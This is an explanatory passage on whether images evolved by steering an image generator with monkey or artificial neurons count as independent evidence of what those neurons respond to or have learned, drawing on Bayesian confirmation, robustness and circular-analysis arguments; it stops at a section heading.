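# Is an image evolved by a neuron through a generator independent evidence of what the neuron has learned?

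## How a neuron steers an image generator

An evolved image is a synthetic picture that researchers make by connecting a visual neuron to an image-generating computer program. The program shows an animal a batch of pictures, the experimenters measure how strongly the neuron fires to each one, and a search procedure uses those measurements to produce the next batch. Over an hour or more, the pictures usually change from grey texture into something with colour and shape, and the neuron ends up firing much faster than at the start. Researchers do much the same with the artificial neurons inside image-recognition networks, where the technique is called feature visualisation.

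How far an evolved image supports conclusions about the neuron or the generator depends on how the image was produced. When a neuron in a monkey's brain steers the generator to something like a face, people may conclude that the neuron has learned to detect faces, and then that the generator must represent the visual world much as the brain does.

### Looking for the image that excites a neuron

Neuroscientists have long described visual neurons by the images that excite them. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) describes a classic example from the 1950s. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed a cat a series of images while recording from its primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, and found a cell that fired in response to edges at a particular orientation. Other groups found neurons further along the visual pathway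 that fire in response to curves, hands and faces.

Earlier experiments depended on investigators choosing the right images to show a neuron. They could not test every image, because even a patch of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has roughly 10^3,010 possible versions (Ponce, Xiao and colleagues, 2019, *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*). Investigators therefore picked images based on a theory or a hunch, either of which could be wrong. The alternative is to let the neuron's response guide the choice of image.

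Steering a generator is easiest with an artificial neuron, which is a small calculation inside a network. The network takes in an image, and the neuron outputs a number, its activation, which serves as the equivalent of a firing rate. In this report, *unit* means whatever supplies the response, whether a single recorded neuron, a small cluster of neurons that one electrode picks up together (a multi-unit site), or an artificial neuron.

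Erhan, Bengio and others introduced the method for artificial units in 2009, under the name activation maximisation. Write a(x) for the activation of the unit when the network receives image x. The goal is the image

x* = arg max a(x),

that is, the x for which a(x) is highest. Because the network is a chain of differentiable operations, a computer can work out for every pixel whether a slightly brighter value would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. This list of slopes is the gradient. The procedure starts from a random image and takes repeated small steps along it:

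x(t+1) = x(t) + ε · ∂a/∂x(t),

where ε is the size of the step. Training a network relies on the same calculus with the roles exchanged. In training, the images stay as they are and the network's weights (its adjustable internal numbers) move. In activation maximisation the weights stay frozen and the image moves. The climb stops at a local peak, with no promise that a higher one does not exist elsewhere. The method has aged well: *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) uses the same objective and the same update rule.

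Searching existing photographs also finds images that excite a unit, but it doesn't show which part of the image is responsible. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a lawn mower in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. If a unit fires to a photograph of a mower on a lawn, it could be responding to the mower or the grass. If an image synthesized from scratch for that unit also contains grass, there is better reason to think that the grass matters.

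Images built from scratch are mostly unrecognizable. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune ran the plain procedure on the "bell pepper" unit of CaffeNet, a standard network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. The resulting image excites the unit strongly, and the network classifies it as a bell pepper, but a person sees only high-frequency noise. Hardly any possible images resemble photographs, and a search that can alter each pixel separately can raise the activation in countless ways without producing a recognizable object. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, trace part of the noise to the layers in which a network skips or merges neighbouring pixels, since these layers stamp a checkerboard pattern on the gradient. They add that nobody fully understands the effect. Such an image does excite the unit, but it gives a person very little idea of what the unit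 does when the network processes a photograph.

The usual remedy is to maximise a(x) − R(x), where the penalty R(x) is large for images with features that photographs lack, such as abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image slightly at every step has a similar effect. These hand-made methods clean up the fine texture but do little to improve the layout, and a search for a bell pepper may still return scraps of shiny green skin scattered over the frame. A built-in preference for some kinds of image is called a prior. Olah and colleagues arrange the options on a scale from no prior to priors trained on real images. Trained priors give the most photorealistic results, but Olah and colleagues point out that they also make it hard to tell which parts of the picture came from the unit and which from the prior.

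### Moving the search into the generator

Nguyen and colleagues worked at the strong end of that scale. They adjusted the input to a generator instead of adjusting pixels directly. A generator is a trained network that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an image.

They took their generator from Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016), *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, and the monkey experiments later used the same generator. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran photographs from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures, through AlexNet, the image classifier of which CaffeNet is a near-copy. AlexNet's sixth layer, fc6, reduces each photograph to 4,096 numbers, and they trained the generator to rebuild the photograph from those numbers. Training penalised differences between the rebuilt picture and the original, both in their pixels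 and in the features that a comparison network extracts from them. It also penalised any sign by which another network, the discriminator, could tell the rebuilt picture from a real photograph. When training penalises only pixel differences, the pictures come out smeared, because the generator averages over all the places where a detail might have been. Without the discriminator, they come out noisy.

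Call this generator G, the latent code z, and the unit's response f. The task is now to find

z* = arg max f(G(z)).

At each step of the search, G turns a code into an image, the unit responds to the image, and the response determines how the code changes. For artificial units, the gradient passes from the unit back through the image and the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed. Nguyen and colleagues also applied a small penalty to the size of the code and clipped its entries to a range typical of real photographs.

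Changing one entry of the code alters many pixels in a coordinated way, so the search tends to produce coherent objects instead of static. The search can only return images that G can draw, a set known as the generator's range. The pictures became much more recognisable, and included lamps, candles and birds. Some of the improvement came from Nguyen and colleagues trying many search settings and keeping the ones whose pictures looked best to them. They also report no correlation between how strongly a unit fired and how recognisable its picture was, which is a reason not to find a picture convincing just because it is clear. They trained networks on doctored photographs to test whether the pictures show what the unit responds to or what the generator tends to draw.

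### Replacing the gradient with evolution

None of this can be applied directly to a brain, because computing a gradient requires every weight between the image and the unit, and nobody knows those weights for a living neuron. Each time an image is shown, an electrode provides only a count of the neuron's spikes (electrical pulses), and this count varies even when the same image is repeated.

Ponce and colleagues therefore replaced the gradient with a genetic algorithm, a search that needs only a score for each candidate. It keeps the codes that score well, mixes them, adds random changes and scores the results. Connor and colleagues had pioneered the use of genetic algorithms to study visual neurons about a decade earlier, and one of their studies described its shapes by 3D curvature and orientation. Ponce and colleagues added the generator and named the combination XDREAM.

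Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, later compared the genetic algorithm with two alternatives on artificial units. One estimated the gradient by making small changes to the code and comparing the responses. The other, natural evolution strategies, also uses only scores. Without noise, both alternatives did better than the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers and worse in the shallower ones. Xiao and Kreiman then made the units fire at random around their true activation, with about twenty spikes for a good image. With this noise, the estimated gradient did worse than the genetic algorithm in all five layers they tried, and natural evolution strategies did worse in three and about as well in two. Since real neurons are noisy, this is a decent argument for the genetic algorithm, though the noise was simulated.

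A run of XDREAM on a monkey goes as follows.

1. The experimenters prepare 40 starting codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, chosen so that the generator draws blurred grey textures.
2. The generator turns each code into a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels.
3. The monkey looks at a small spot on a screen, for a reward of water or juice. Each image appears for 100 milliseconds over the part of the visual field to which the unit responds, and a blank screen of 100 to 200 milliseconds follows. Mixed in with the 40 synthetic images are 40 reference images, among them faces, body parts, places and line drawings.
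4. The computer counts spikes between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears and subtracts the background rate. The result is the score of that code.
5. The ten codes with the highest scores pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm makes thirty new ones, each from two parents, with one parent supplying about three quarters of the numbers and the other a quarter. Every number in a new code then has a one-in-four chance of a random mutation.
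6. The cycle repeats for up to 250 generations, or one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey is willing to keep looking at the spot.

Selection in the fifth step is fairly gentle. The algorithm standardises the scores within each generation and converts them into probabilities of becoming a parent. An image one standard deviation above the average is only about 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. Each image appears once per generation, so a code can enter the top ten because of a single chance burst of spikes, but it must score well again in the next generation to stay there.

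The loop has stayed the same, but some details have since changed. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds across the visual hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) count spikes from 50 to 200 milliseconds and use a different evolutionary search, CMA-ES, which samples new codes from a distribution around the current best estimate and reshapes that distribution as scores come in. They also run a second generator, BigGAN, alongside the original.

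### Unit Ri-10 and the 46 experiments

The clearest example in Ponce and colleagues is a single neuron, Ri-10, in the posterior part of a monkey's inferior temporal cortex. This region, IT for short, lies late in the pathway that handles object recognition. At the start of the run Ri-10 fired more to the reference images than to the synthetic textures. Over 210 generations the order reversed. A curve fitted to the average response per generation rose by 51.5 spikes per second for the synthetic images and fell by 15.5 for the reference images, presumably because the neuron adapted to seeing them again and again. (The paper's main text gives both figures "per generation", but its methods section defines them as the height of the fitted curve, which means the change over the whole run. A neuron that gained 51.5 spikes per second in every generation would finish above ten thousand.)

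The final picture shows a brown object on a plain background, topped by a smaller, rounder, pinkish-brown region with several small dark spots. The object is in the left half of the frame, as expected for a neuron in the right hemisphere. Runs on other days ended in similar pictures. Two days after the first run, the team tested Ri-10 on 2,550 natural images and the best synthetic image from each generation. The later synthetic images still drew larger responses than the earlier ones, so the rise during the first run was not due to a temporary state of the neuron. Of the ten natural images that drew the most spikes, five showed the head and torso of a monkey. Inanimate and straight-edged objects drew the weakest responses.

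Ponce and colleagues ran 46 such experiments on neurons and multi-unit sites in the IT cortex of six monkeys. The response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the run in 45 of them, with average rises between 25 and 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. Responses to the reference images mostly held steady or fell slightly, and changed significantly in 15 experiments. This contrast rules out the possibility that the neurons simply became more excitable during the session. However, the synthetic images started as blurred grey textures, which are easy to improve on.

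Beating natural images is harder. The team compared the highest response to any synthetic image with the highest response to any reference image in the same experiment. The evolved image did significantly better in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly worse in one, and the two did not differ significantly in the other 21. One site where natural images came out ahead, Ge-7, fired slightly more (by four spikes per second on average) to photographs of an animal-care worker in a protective mask and gown. The photographs came from sets of a few thousand at most, so even in the experiments the evolved image won, an untested photograph might have done better.

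### What the spikes can and cannot change

The neuron influences the picture only through its spike counts. Each count becomes a score, and the scores determine which codes survive and which become parents. The changes to the codes are random, and the spikes affect only which changes persist. A full run of 250 generations contains 10,000 presentations of synthetic images, so the neuron contributes at most 10,000 noisy numbers to the final picture.

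The neuron's responses determine which code is selected, but everything else that shapes the image was fixed before the experiment began. Ponce and colleagues downloaded the trained generator and used it "without further training", so the spikes never alter its weights. Nor do they alter the ImageNet photographs on which Dosovitskiy and Brox trained it, or the layer of AlexNet that gave the code its meaning. When the final image contains a soft brown curve with dark spots, the neuron's responses have determined the code, and the generator has supplied the colours, the textures and the tendency of certain things to appear together. With a different generator, the same neuron's responses would have selected from a different set of images.

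### Four claims about one picture

Researchers draw at least four different claims from an evolved image, often within a single paragraph.

The *response claim* is that a particular image drives a particular unit strongly. Ponce and colleagues make this claim when they report that evolved images excited neurons more than large numbers of natural images did. The experiment measures the neurons' responses directly, and its 46 runs are good evidence for the claim.

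The *selectivity claim* is that the unit responds to some feature F, say a face or a dark spot on a pale ground, across ordinary images. It concerns all of the unit's responses, including weak ones, while the evolved image shows only what produced a response at the top of the range. Ponce and colleagues say that their images "give us a best glimpse at what IT neurons are tuned to". *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity and gaze behavior*, which uses the same generator, treats evolved images as pictures of the information that a cortical site encodes. Xiao and Kreiman are more cautious, and hold that finding the best stimulus, or even a varied set of them, does not fully explain what a neuron does.

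The *learning claim* is that the unit came to respond to F through experience or training. Papers on artificial units often include this claim in their description of the method. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, present activation maximisation as a way to study what each neuron "has learned to detect". For the monkeys, the claim rests on cases like Ge-7, whose evolved images somewhat resembled the masked staff the animal saw every day. Ponce and colleagues take such images to indicate "a major role for experience" in shaping what neurons respond to. A firing rate recorded in an adult animal doesn't show how the neuron came to respond that way, so the learning claim needs evidence from outside the run.

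The *correspondence claim* is that the generator, or an artificial network related to it, represents the same features as the brain. Wang and Ponce come close to it when they describe the ability of neurons to steer a generator's latent variables as a "more causal sense of alignment" between the two. Ponce and colleagues chose their generator in 2019 partly because they expected it to resemble the brain. They reasoned that the brain also learns from real-world images, so its preferred images should follow the statistics of natural ones, and that networks like AlexNet imitate some of the computation along the visual pathway. This was a sensible way to choose a generator, but it means they assumed the resemblance from the start, and a successful run does not by itself establish it.

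## What would make the image independent evidence

Suppose a run like the one on Ri-10 ends in a picture that looks like a face. Anyone who takes the picture as evidence that the neuron responds to faces is relying on two probabilities: how likely such a picture would be if the neuron did respond to faces, and how likely it would be if the neuron did not. The likelihood ratio divides one by the other. Write H for the claim and C for the event that the procedure produces a picture people find convincing. Then

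likelihood ratio = P(C | H) / P(C | not-H).

By Bayes's theorem, seeing the picture should multiply a person's odds on the claim by this ratio. If the ratio is 1, the odds should not change, however striking the picture is.

### How often the picture would appear anyway

Suppose a convincing picture appears 90% of the time when the claim is true and 2% of the time when it is false. The picture is then 0.9 / 0.02 = 45 times as likely if the claim is true. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 10 in favor of the claim would end with odds of 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82%.

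Suppose the researchers make 20 independent attempts and report the best one. If the claim is false, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing a convincing picture, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%. With the numerator still at 0.9, the ratio falls to about 2.7, and the odds of 1 to 10 rise only to 0.27 to 1, a probability of about 21%. Strictly, the numerator rises too, because 20 attempts on a true claim will almost always produce something convincing, but that lifts the ratio only to 3.0. After 35 attempts, a convincing picture is more likely than not even if the claim is false.

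Each neuron, search setting or description tried can count as an attempt, just as each run can. Researchers might record from twenty neurons and print the most face-like result. Or they might look at a single picture and be equally impressed if it resembled a face, a hand, a banana or any of seventeen other things. Both cases involve twenty attempts, so roughly the same arithmetic applies as for repeated runs.

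*Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), which analyzes how generative AI produces false positives in science, uses these figures as its running example. Its slogan is "evidence lives in the denominator". The numerator cannot exceed 1, so once true claims usually yield convincing pictures, only a smaller denominator can make the ratio much larger.

They add that the slogan holds only where the numerator, the probability that a true claim produces a convincing picture, is already close to 1. For evolved images it may not be, since a neuron could respond reliably to faces and still steer the generator to a brown smear. If the numerator were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the ratio would drop from 45 to 15. An unconvincing picture would also be much weaker evidence against the claim, cutting its odds to about seven tenths of their previous value instead of about a tenth.

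A *null run* is the direct way to estimate the denominator, which can't be determined from the picture alone. It repeats the whole procedure with the link between image and response broken, for instance by shuffling the responses among the images. Kamitani and Shirakawa stress that this control has to cover every step, including the choice of which picture to print, because testing only the generator misses the effect of picking the best result. They also point out that a claim can be false in several ways, each with its own denominator. A shuffled run estimates how often a face appears when the responses carry no information, but not how often one appears when the neuron responds to round things or to pinkish-brown ones.

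### Phantom evidence

How surprising a convincing face is depends on how often the search would produce one for a neuron that doesn't respond to faces. If one run in 50 would, then the face is a one-in-50 event. People can overrate the picture by comparing it with every possible image instead. An output of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each allows roughly 10^473,000 different images, but the generator cannot produce most of them, and it produces some kinds far more readily than others.

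Kamitani and Shirakawa call the number of options the observer imagines N, and define the effective number of options, k_eff, as 1 / P(C | not-H) for a single attempt. Phantom evidence is the gap between the two on a logarithmic scale, log(N / k_eff), plus terms for repeated attempts and for leaks of the answer into the analysis. In their example, N is a million and k_eff is 50. The observer then believes the likelihood ratio is 900,000, when it is really 45, or 2.7 once the researchers have picked the best of 20. The real ratio can never exceed k_eff. A sharper or larger picture raises N but not k_eff, so it seems more improbable without being stronger evidence.

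No careful neuroscientist treats every possible arrangement of pixels as equally likely, and good laboratories measure chance levels with shuffled data. Kamitani and Shirakawa grant this objection. They present N as the baseline an audience assumes without thinking, so phantom evidence measures the gap between what researchers report and what readers take away. They also use the formula to identify how overestimates arise rather than to calculate their exact size, since nobody can list every analysis a team might have tried. That seems the right way to use it here too.

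Their argument about polishing is more exact. Information about the unit passes in one direction, from its spikes to the image and then to a person's judgement. For a one-way chain of this kind, a theorem called the data-processing inequality guarantees that no step can add information about the start of the chain:

I(unit; spikes) ≥ I(unit; image) ≥ I(unit; judgement).

Here I(A; B) is the average amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. If someone sharpens the final picture or redraws it with a more photorealistic generator, the new detail comes from the software, which may hold a great deal of information about faces but holds none about this neuron. Kamitani and Shirakawa give the example of reconstructing pictures from brain scans, where a generator can produce a photorealistic image even if the brain signal contributes almost nothing.

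The inequality has two limits. First, processing can stop information from being lost, so a cleaner rendering may help a viewer notice a shape that the spikes did select. Second, the inequality applies only to what happens after the recording. During a run, each new generation of images evokes new spikes, so a different generator would produce different data and might well teach the experimenters more.

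### Independent of what?

An evolved image can be independent of the experimenter's choice of stimuli, of earlier evidence about the unit, or of the theory being tested. It can be independent of any one of these without being independent of the others.

The easiest kind of independence to recognise is independence from the experimenter's choice of stimuli, where the result does not depend on which pictures the experimenter chose to show. Results from a fixed set of test photographs do depend on that choice. If a third of the photographs show faces, finding faces among the ten that activate a neuron most strongly is unsurprising.

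Independence from earlier evidence takes more work to define. Three of the six monkeys in Ponce and colleagues had electrodes in areas that, judging by their responses to photographs, prefer faces. How much does a face-like evolved image add for someone who already knows that? Fitelson (2001), in *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications*, builds a formal answer partly on the work of the philosopher C. S. Peirce. Two pieces of evidence, E1 and E2, are independent regarding H when each supports H to the same degree whether or not one already has the other. With support measured by the likelihood ratio (LR), the combined ratio is always

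LR(E1 and E2) = LR(E1) × LR(E2 | E1),

where the last term is the ratio for E2 once E1 is known. Independence means that this term is simply LR(E2), so the two ratios multiply. If the photographs gave a ratio of 5 and the evolved image one of 45, the two together would give 225.

*Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon, 2017) gives conditions that guarantee two pieces of evidence support a hypothesis H more strongly together than either does alone. Each piece must support H by itself, and the two must be statistically independent both when H is true and when H is false. They can still be correlated overall. For example, if a neuron responds to faces (H), it will tend both to fire at photographs of faces and to evolve face-like pictures. This correlation is harmless because H accounts for it.

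The problem arises when H is false and something else explains both results. Ponce and colleagues' site Ge-15 repeatedly evolved a black dot on a tan background, and they suggest that it may resemble known neurons that respond best to a single eye. Suppose such a site also fires at photographs of faces. Both results would support the claim that it responds to eyes, but a site that responds to any dark spot on a pale background would produce them too. Under that second explanation, the response to the photographs already makes the dot very likely, so the evolved image does almost nothing to rule that explanation out.

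Using different equipment or materials for the two tests does not remove the problem, as Stegenga and Menon show with an invented murder. Half the suspects live in La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood, which the police analyse with unrelated tools. Of the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others, so each clue favours La Jolla by a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying the ratios gives 2.25. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the correct combined ratio is 0.5, and the two clues together favour the suspects from elsewhere. Stegenga and Menon don't suggest that such reversals are common in science, but the example shows why ratios for separate results cannot simply be multiplied.

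A more familiar failure is a shared weak point. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists using several fixation methods and both light and electron microscopes saw a structure, the mesosome, inside bacteria. Most later concluded that it was an artefact, and Stegenga and Menon trace the agreement to a shared technique for preparing the samples. They call this kind of agreement "pseudorobustness", a term they credit to the philosopher William Wimsatt (1981). The conclusion can still be true despite a shared weak point. In 1944 Avery, MacLeod and McCarty gave six kinds of evidence that DNA carries hereditary traits between bacteria, all from samples purified in the same way. Critics reasonably objected that the samples might contain traces of protein, but the conclusion about DNA was correct.

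The generator could be such a weak point for evolved images. Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments, all with one generator. Kamitani and Shirakawa give a formula by which n results with a common correlation ρ carry as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If ρ were only 0.1, the 46 experiments would count as about eight, and further experiments could never bring the total above ten. Nobody has measured ρ for this case, and its value would depend on the claim. It could be small for the claim that evolved images excite neurons, but large for the claim that neurons prefer soft brown curves, if this generator tends to draw them.

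Some shared assumptions are harmless. All 46 experiments also relied on the physics of electrodes, which nobody doubts. Claveau (2013) describes a useful criterion from the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, by which evidence is varied to the extent that its sources do not share potential reasons for being unreliable. This makes independence a matter of degree. Claveau's example is two physics experiments, OPERA and ICARUS, which could both produce evidence on whether neutrinos travel faster than light but were only partly independent of each other.

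Schupbach (2018), in *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, doubts that probabilistic independence captures what scientists want from varied evidence. Even if H is false, some rival may explain all the results, and each result then makes the others more likely, as with the dark spot. He proposes that a new test adds the right kind of variety when it can rule out a rival explanation that the earlier results did not. Stegenga and Menon still defend their conditions as sufficient for some gain, but they concede that the gain is modest and that experimenters can seldom check whether the conditions hold. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the agreement is between models. For planning an experiment on neurons, though, Schupbach's account gives better guidance. Under it, the experimenter should show site Ge-15 an eye without a dark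 pupil, and a dark spot that is not an eye.

Evidence is not independent of the theory under test if the procedure would give the same answer whether or not the theory is true. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained the generator on photographs, so its images tend to have the colours and textures of photographs. Even noise with a little selection would produce a somewhat natural-looking image. The natural look of an evolved image is therefore no evidence that the neuron's preferences came from experience of the natural world.

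### Circular analysis

Evidence can also lose its independence when researchers analyse it. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, call an analysis circular if its assumptions distort its results. They worry most about double dipping, in which researchers use the same data to select what to look at and then to test it.

Their demonstration used brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. From the inferior temporal cortex, they kept only the voxels (small cubes of scanned brain) whose activity differed between some pair of conditions. They chose these voxels using all the data, then used half the data to train a classifier and the other half to test it. The classifier identified the judgement task and the category of object with over 90% accuracy,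 where guessing would give 50%. They got equivalent results when they fed random numbers through the same analysis. When they chose the voxels without looking at the test data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, so double dipping had produced that finding entirely. Accuracy for the category fell to about 75%, so double dipping had exaggerated a real effect.

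Kriegeskorte and colleagues examined 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008. They found at least one analysis of this kind in 57 of them, and another 20 gave too little detail to tell. The distortion may have been small or irrelevant to a paper's main claim, so they did not conclude that all of these papers were wrong. They also warned that single-neuron studies run the same risk when researchers pick neurons for their selectivity and then measure that selectivity on the same data.

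An evolution run selects images by their scores, so the winning image's score is partly due to luck. If 10,000 images all drove a neuron equally well and the measurement noise were bell-shaped, the best single score would typically lie about 3.7 standard deviations above the average, by Kamitani and Shirakawa's figures. XDREAM's repeat tests of its best codes limit the problem, but the cleanest remedy is to collect new data, as Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend. Ponce and colleagues did this for neuron Ri-10 two days after its run, showing each image 10 to 12 times and averaging the responses, so this objection doesn't apply to their claim about how that neuron responds.

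Interpretation can also be circular, and recording new spikes does not fix that. Ponce and colleagues describe Ri-23 as a face-selective unit and report that it evolved something face-like in the left half of the picture, which is easiest to see with the right half covered. They had a good reason to look at the left half, because this part of the brain processes that side of the visual field. Still, anyone who knows that the unit prefers faces will find a face more easily. If that knowledge helps someone see the face, the picture cannot count as separate support for the preference.

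Kamitani and Shirakawa call this leakage, meaning that information about the answer enters the analysis by an unintended route. They distinguish it from selection, which is reporting the best of many attempts. Researchers can correct for selection by setting their criteria in advance and counting their attempts, but such corrections don't remove leakage. Removing it requires independent data or, in this case, judges who know nothing about the unit.

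### The argument for the learning claim

An evolved image supports the learning claim only through several intermediate steps. For a unit and a feature F, the argument runs:

1. The unit's responses, and not only the generator, shaped the image.
2. The generator could have drawn the rival features as well as F.
3. F is in the image, and F is what makes the unit respond to it.
4. What drives the unit's strongest responses also governs its responses to ordinary images.
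5. The unit's selectivity for F came from experience or training.

Therefore the unit has learned to respond to F.

Each premise can fail even if those before it hold. The neuron's responses might steer the search to a face only because the generator draws faces well and bicycles badly. The picture might contain a face, but the neuron might be responding to its outline. A face might produce the highest firing rate, but the neuron's responses to ordinary photographs might depend on curvature or colour. And a neuron might respond consistently to faces because of how the brain develops before the animal has seen any. Even if each premise has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is only about a third.

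The response claim needs none of the five premises, and the selectivity claim needs the first four. Nearly all the support for the word "learned" comes from the fifth. That premise is easier to defend for an artificial unit than for a neuron in an adult monkey, because researchers can compare a trained network with an untrained copy but have no untrained copy of the monkey.

Evidence weakens as it passes along such a chain. Roche and Shogenji prove a general version of this in *Dwindling Confirmation*. If evidence E supports hypothesis H1, H1 supports hypothesis H2, and E bears on H2 only through H1, then E supports H2 less than it supports H1.

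An evolved image can be much weaker evidence that a unit learned to respond to faces than that it responds to them. In the earlier numbers, the probability of the picture is 0.9 if the unit responds to faces and 0.02 if it does not, which gives a ratio of 45 for the selectivity claim. If the unit learned to respond to faces, the probability is still 0.9. If it did not learn to, it may respond to faces anyway. Suppose the chance of that is one half. The probability of the picture is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.46, and the ratio for the learning claim is 0.9 / 0.46, or about 2. Even a picture that never appears unless the unit responds to faces would give a ratio of exactly 2. The one-half is an assumption, and the ratio would be higher if unlearned face neurons were rare (about 8 if the chance were one in ten). Settling that number requires evidence about where selectivity comes from,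 which more evolved images from adult animals cannot provide.

### What the neuron's selection secures

The best argument for treating evolved images as independent evidence is that no experimenter picked them. The starting textures contain no faces, bodies or buildings, and the algorithm then selects images only by the spikes they evoke. Ponce and colleagues emphasise that this avoids assumptions about features and categories, and that it finds effective images "in a manner independent from the hand-picked image set". Some of the results support this. One site evolved a small black square, and another something black with orange below it. A neuroscientist would be unlikely to include either in a list of stimuli, so the experimenters' expectations cannot have produced them.

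Evolving an image through a generator makes the result independent of the experimenter's choice of stimuli. This lowers the probability of getting a face from a neuron that doesn't respond to faces, because a face can no longer turn up just because somebody showed the neuron mostly faces. If the evolved image agrees with the photographs that activate the neuron most, that agreement is also stronger evidence than agreement between two sets of photographs that the same person chose.

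It does not provide the other two kinds of independence. Someone who already knows the unit's preferences can still read them into the picture. And although no person chose the individual images, people chose the photographs and training method that determined what images the generator can produce.

Dosovitskiy and Brox built the generator without any of these neurons in mind, which allows a stronger argument than the one from hand-picking. The generator's biases are the same for every site, so they alone cannot explain why one site repeatedly ends with a pinkish-brown body and another with a black square when both start from the same kind of textures. Chance could explain the difference between a single pair of runs, but not if each site returns to its own kind of picture run after run. Comparing sites therefore tests the first premise, that the responses shaped the image, without requiring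 anyone to say what the picture shows.

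## What the firing rate contributes to the image

In a successful run, the neuron's average firing rate rises from one generation of images to the next. If the responses were unrelated to the images, selecting on them would not tend to raise the average, so a steady rise is good evidence that the search found something the neuron responds to. It does not show which part of the picture that is. The first premise, that the responses and not only the generator shaped the image, is therefore easy to establish for something in the image, but much harder to establish for the face or animal that a viewer notices.

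### Content that the neuron did not select

Ponce and colleagues ran six experiments on four recording sites in the primary visual cortex (V1) of a seventh monkey, and the firing rate rose in all six, by a median of 84 spikes per second. Each site responded to a patch of the visual field about 0.8 degrees across, while the images were 3 degrees across, so only about 7% of each image fell inside the patch. The rest of the image may have affected the firing rate somewhat, since the surroundings of a V1 neuron's patch can dampen its firing, but the site had very little influence on what appeared there. The generator filled that area anyway, because it draws the whole frame from a single code.

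Irrelevant content can also spread inside the patch. A new code inherits most of its numbers from one parent, so its image tends to keep the parent's other content along with the feature that gave the parent a high score, an effect geneticists call hitchhiking.

Ponce and colleagues identified one feature that came from the generator. Some of their evolved images, including two of the three final images for neuron Ri-10, contain a patch of the same shape to the right of centre. The patch also appeared in the same place in some simulated runs, so they attributed it to mode collapse, a fault that makes a generator produce similar images repeatedly. They judged that the patch was easy to recognise and did not affect their interpretations. That is reasonable for a patch with a fixed appearance and position, but an artefact of the generator that blended into the rest of the picture would be much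 harder to spot.

Even the firing rate that the search reaches depends partly on the search algorithm. Wang and Ponce (2022), in *High-performance Evolutionary Algorithms for Online Neuron Control*, ran the genetic algorithm and a version of CMA-ES on the same neurons through the same generator. In the 12 experiments where at least one algorithm raised the firing rate, CMA-ES reached a final rate about 44% higher than the genetic algorithm did.

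They also tested an unguided search on artificial units, which draws 3,000 random codes and keeps the best. On average it reached 14% of the highest activation that any algorithm had found for the unit, against 70% for CMA-ES. Picking the best of many images therefore cannot account for a large rise in activation. The comparison covers only activation, so it doesn't show whether the unguided images looked less like objects.

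### How much the spikes can specify

Information theory puts a ceiling on the neuron's contribution. Picking one of M equally likely options conveys log₂ M bits. If the algorithm learned only which 10 of the 40 images in a generation should survive, it would learn at most

log₂ C(40, 10) = log₂ 847,660,528 ≈ 29.7 bits.

If it learned the full ranking of the 40 images, the limit would be log₂ 40! ≈ 159 bits.

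Ponce and colleagues mention ranking the codes in a figure caption, but according to their methods section, the genetic algorithm also used firing rates. The ten best codes survive, which accounts for the 29.7 bits. The rates set each code's chance of becoming a parent, in proportion to exp(z/2), where z is the standardised score. Rates can hold more information than ranks, so the limit of 159 bits does not strictly apply. But the choice of parents depends so weakly on the scores that it transmits very little of the extra information. If the scores follow a bell curve, each draw of a parent conveys about (0.5² / 2) / ln 2 ≈ 0.18 bits about them, so the sixty draws needed for thirty new codes add at most 11 bits. The total is roughly 40 bits per generation, or 8,500 over the 210 generations of Ri-10's run.

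CMA-ES moves its estimate towards a weighted average of the highest-ranking codes and does not use the size of the differences between scores, so a generation of 40 can contribute at most 159 bits. Wang and Ponce note that a typical run shows a neuron 1,000 to 3,000 images, fewer than the 4,096 numbers in the code, so the search cannot try every direction even once.

Noise lowers these figures considerably. In one of the noisier simulations by Xiao and Kreiman, a good image evoked about five spikes, and repeated responses to the same images correlated at only 0.08. If signal and noise both follow bell curves, one such response carries ½ log₂(1 / 0.92) ≈ 0.06 bits about the unit's true preference. Over 10,000 presentations, that comes to very roughly 600 bits, since the correlation may change as the images improve. The search still found images that activated around half the units more strongly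 than any of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet did, in every layer they tested except the deepest.

An uncompressed colour image of 256 by 256 pixels takes about 1.6 million bits to store. The generator can turn a few hundred bits of guidance into a detailed picture because it already contains most of the detail. The neuron's contribution can still be important, because ten bits are enough to pick one of a thousand categories. A neuron's responses could select a pinkish face on the left of the frame with very little information, while the generator supplied the shape of the nostrils. The bound limits how much detail can come from the neuron, but a viewer cannot tell from the picture which details those are.

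### Runs repeated on the same unit

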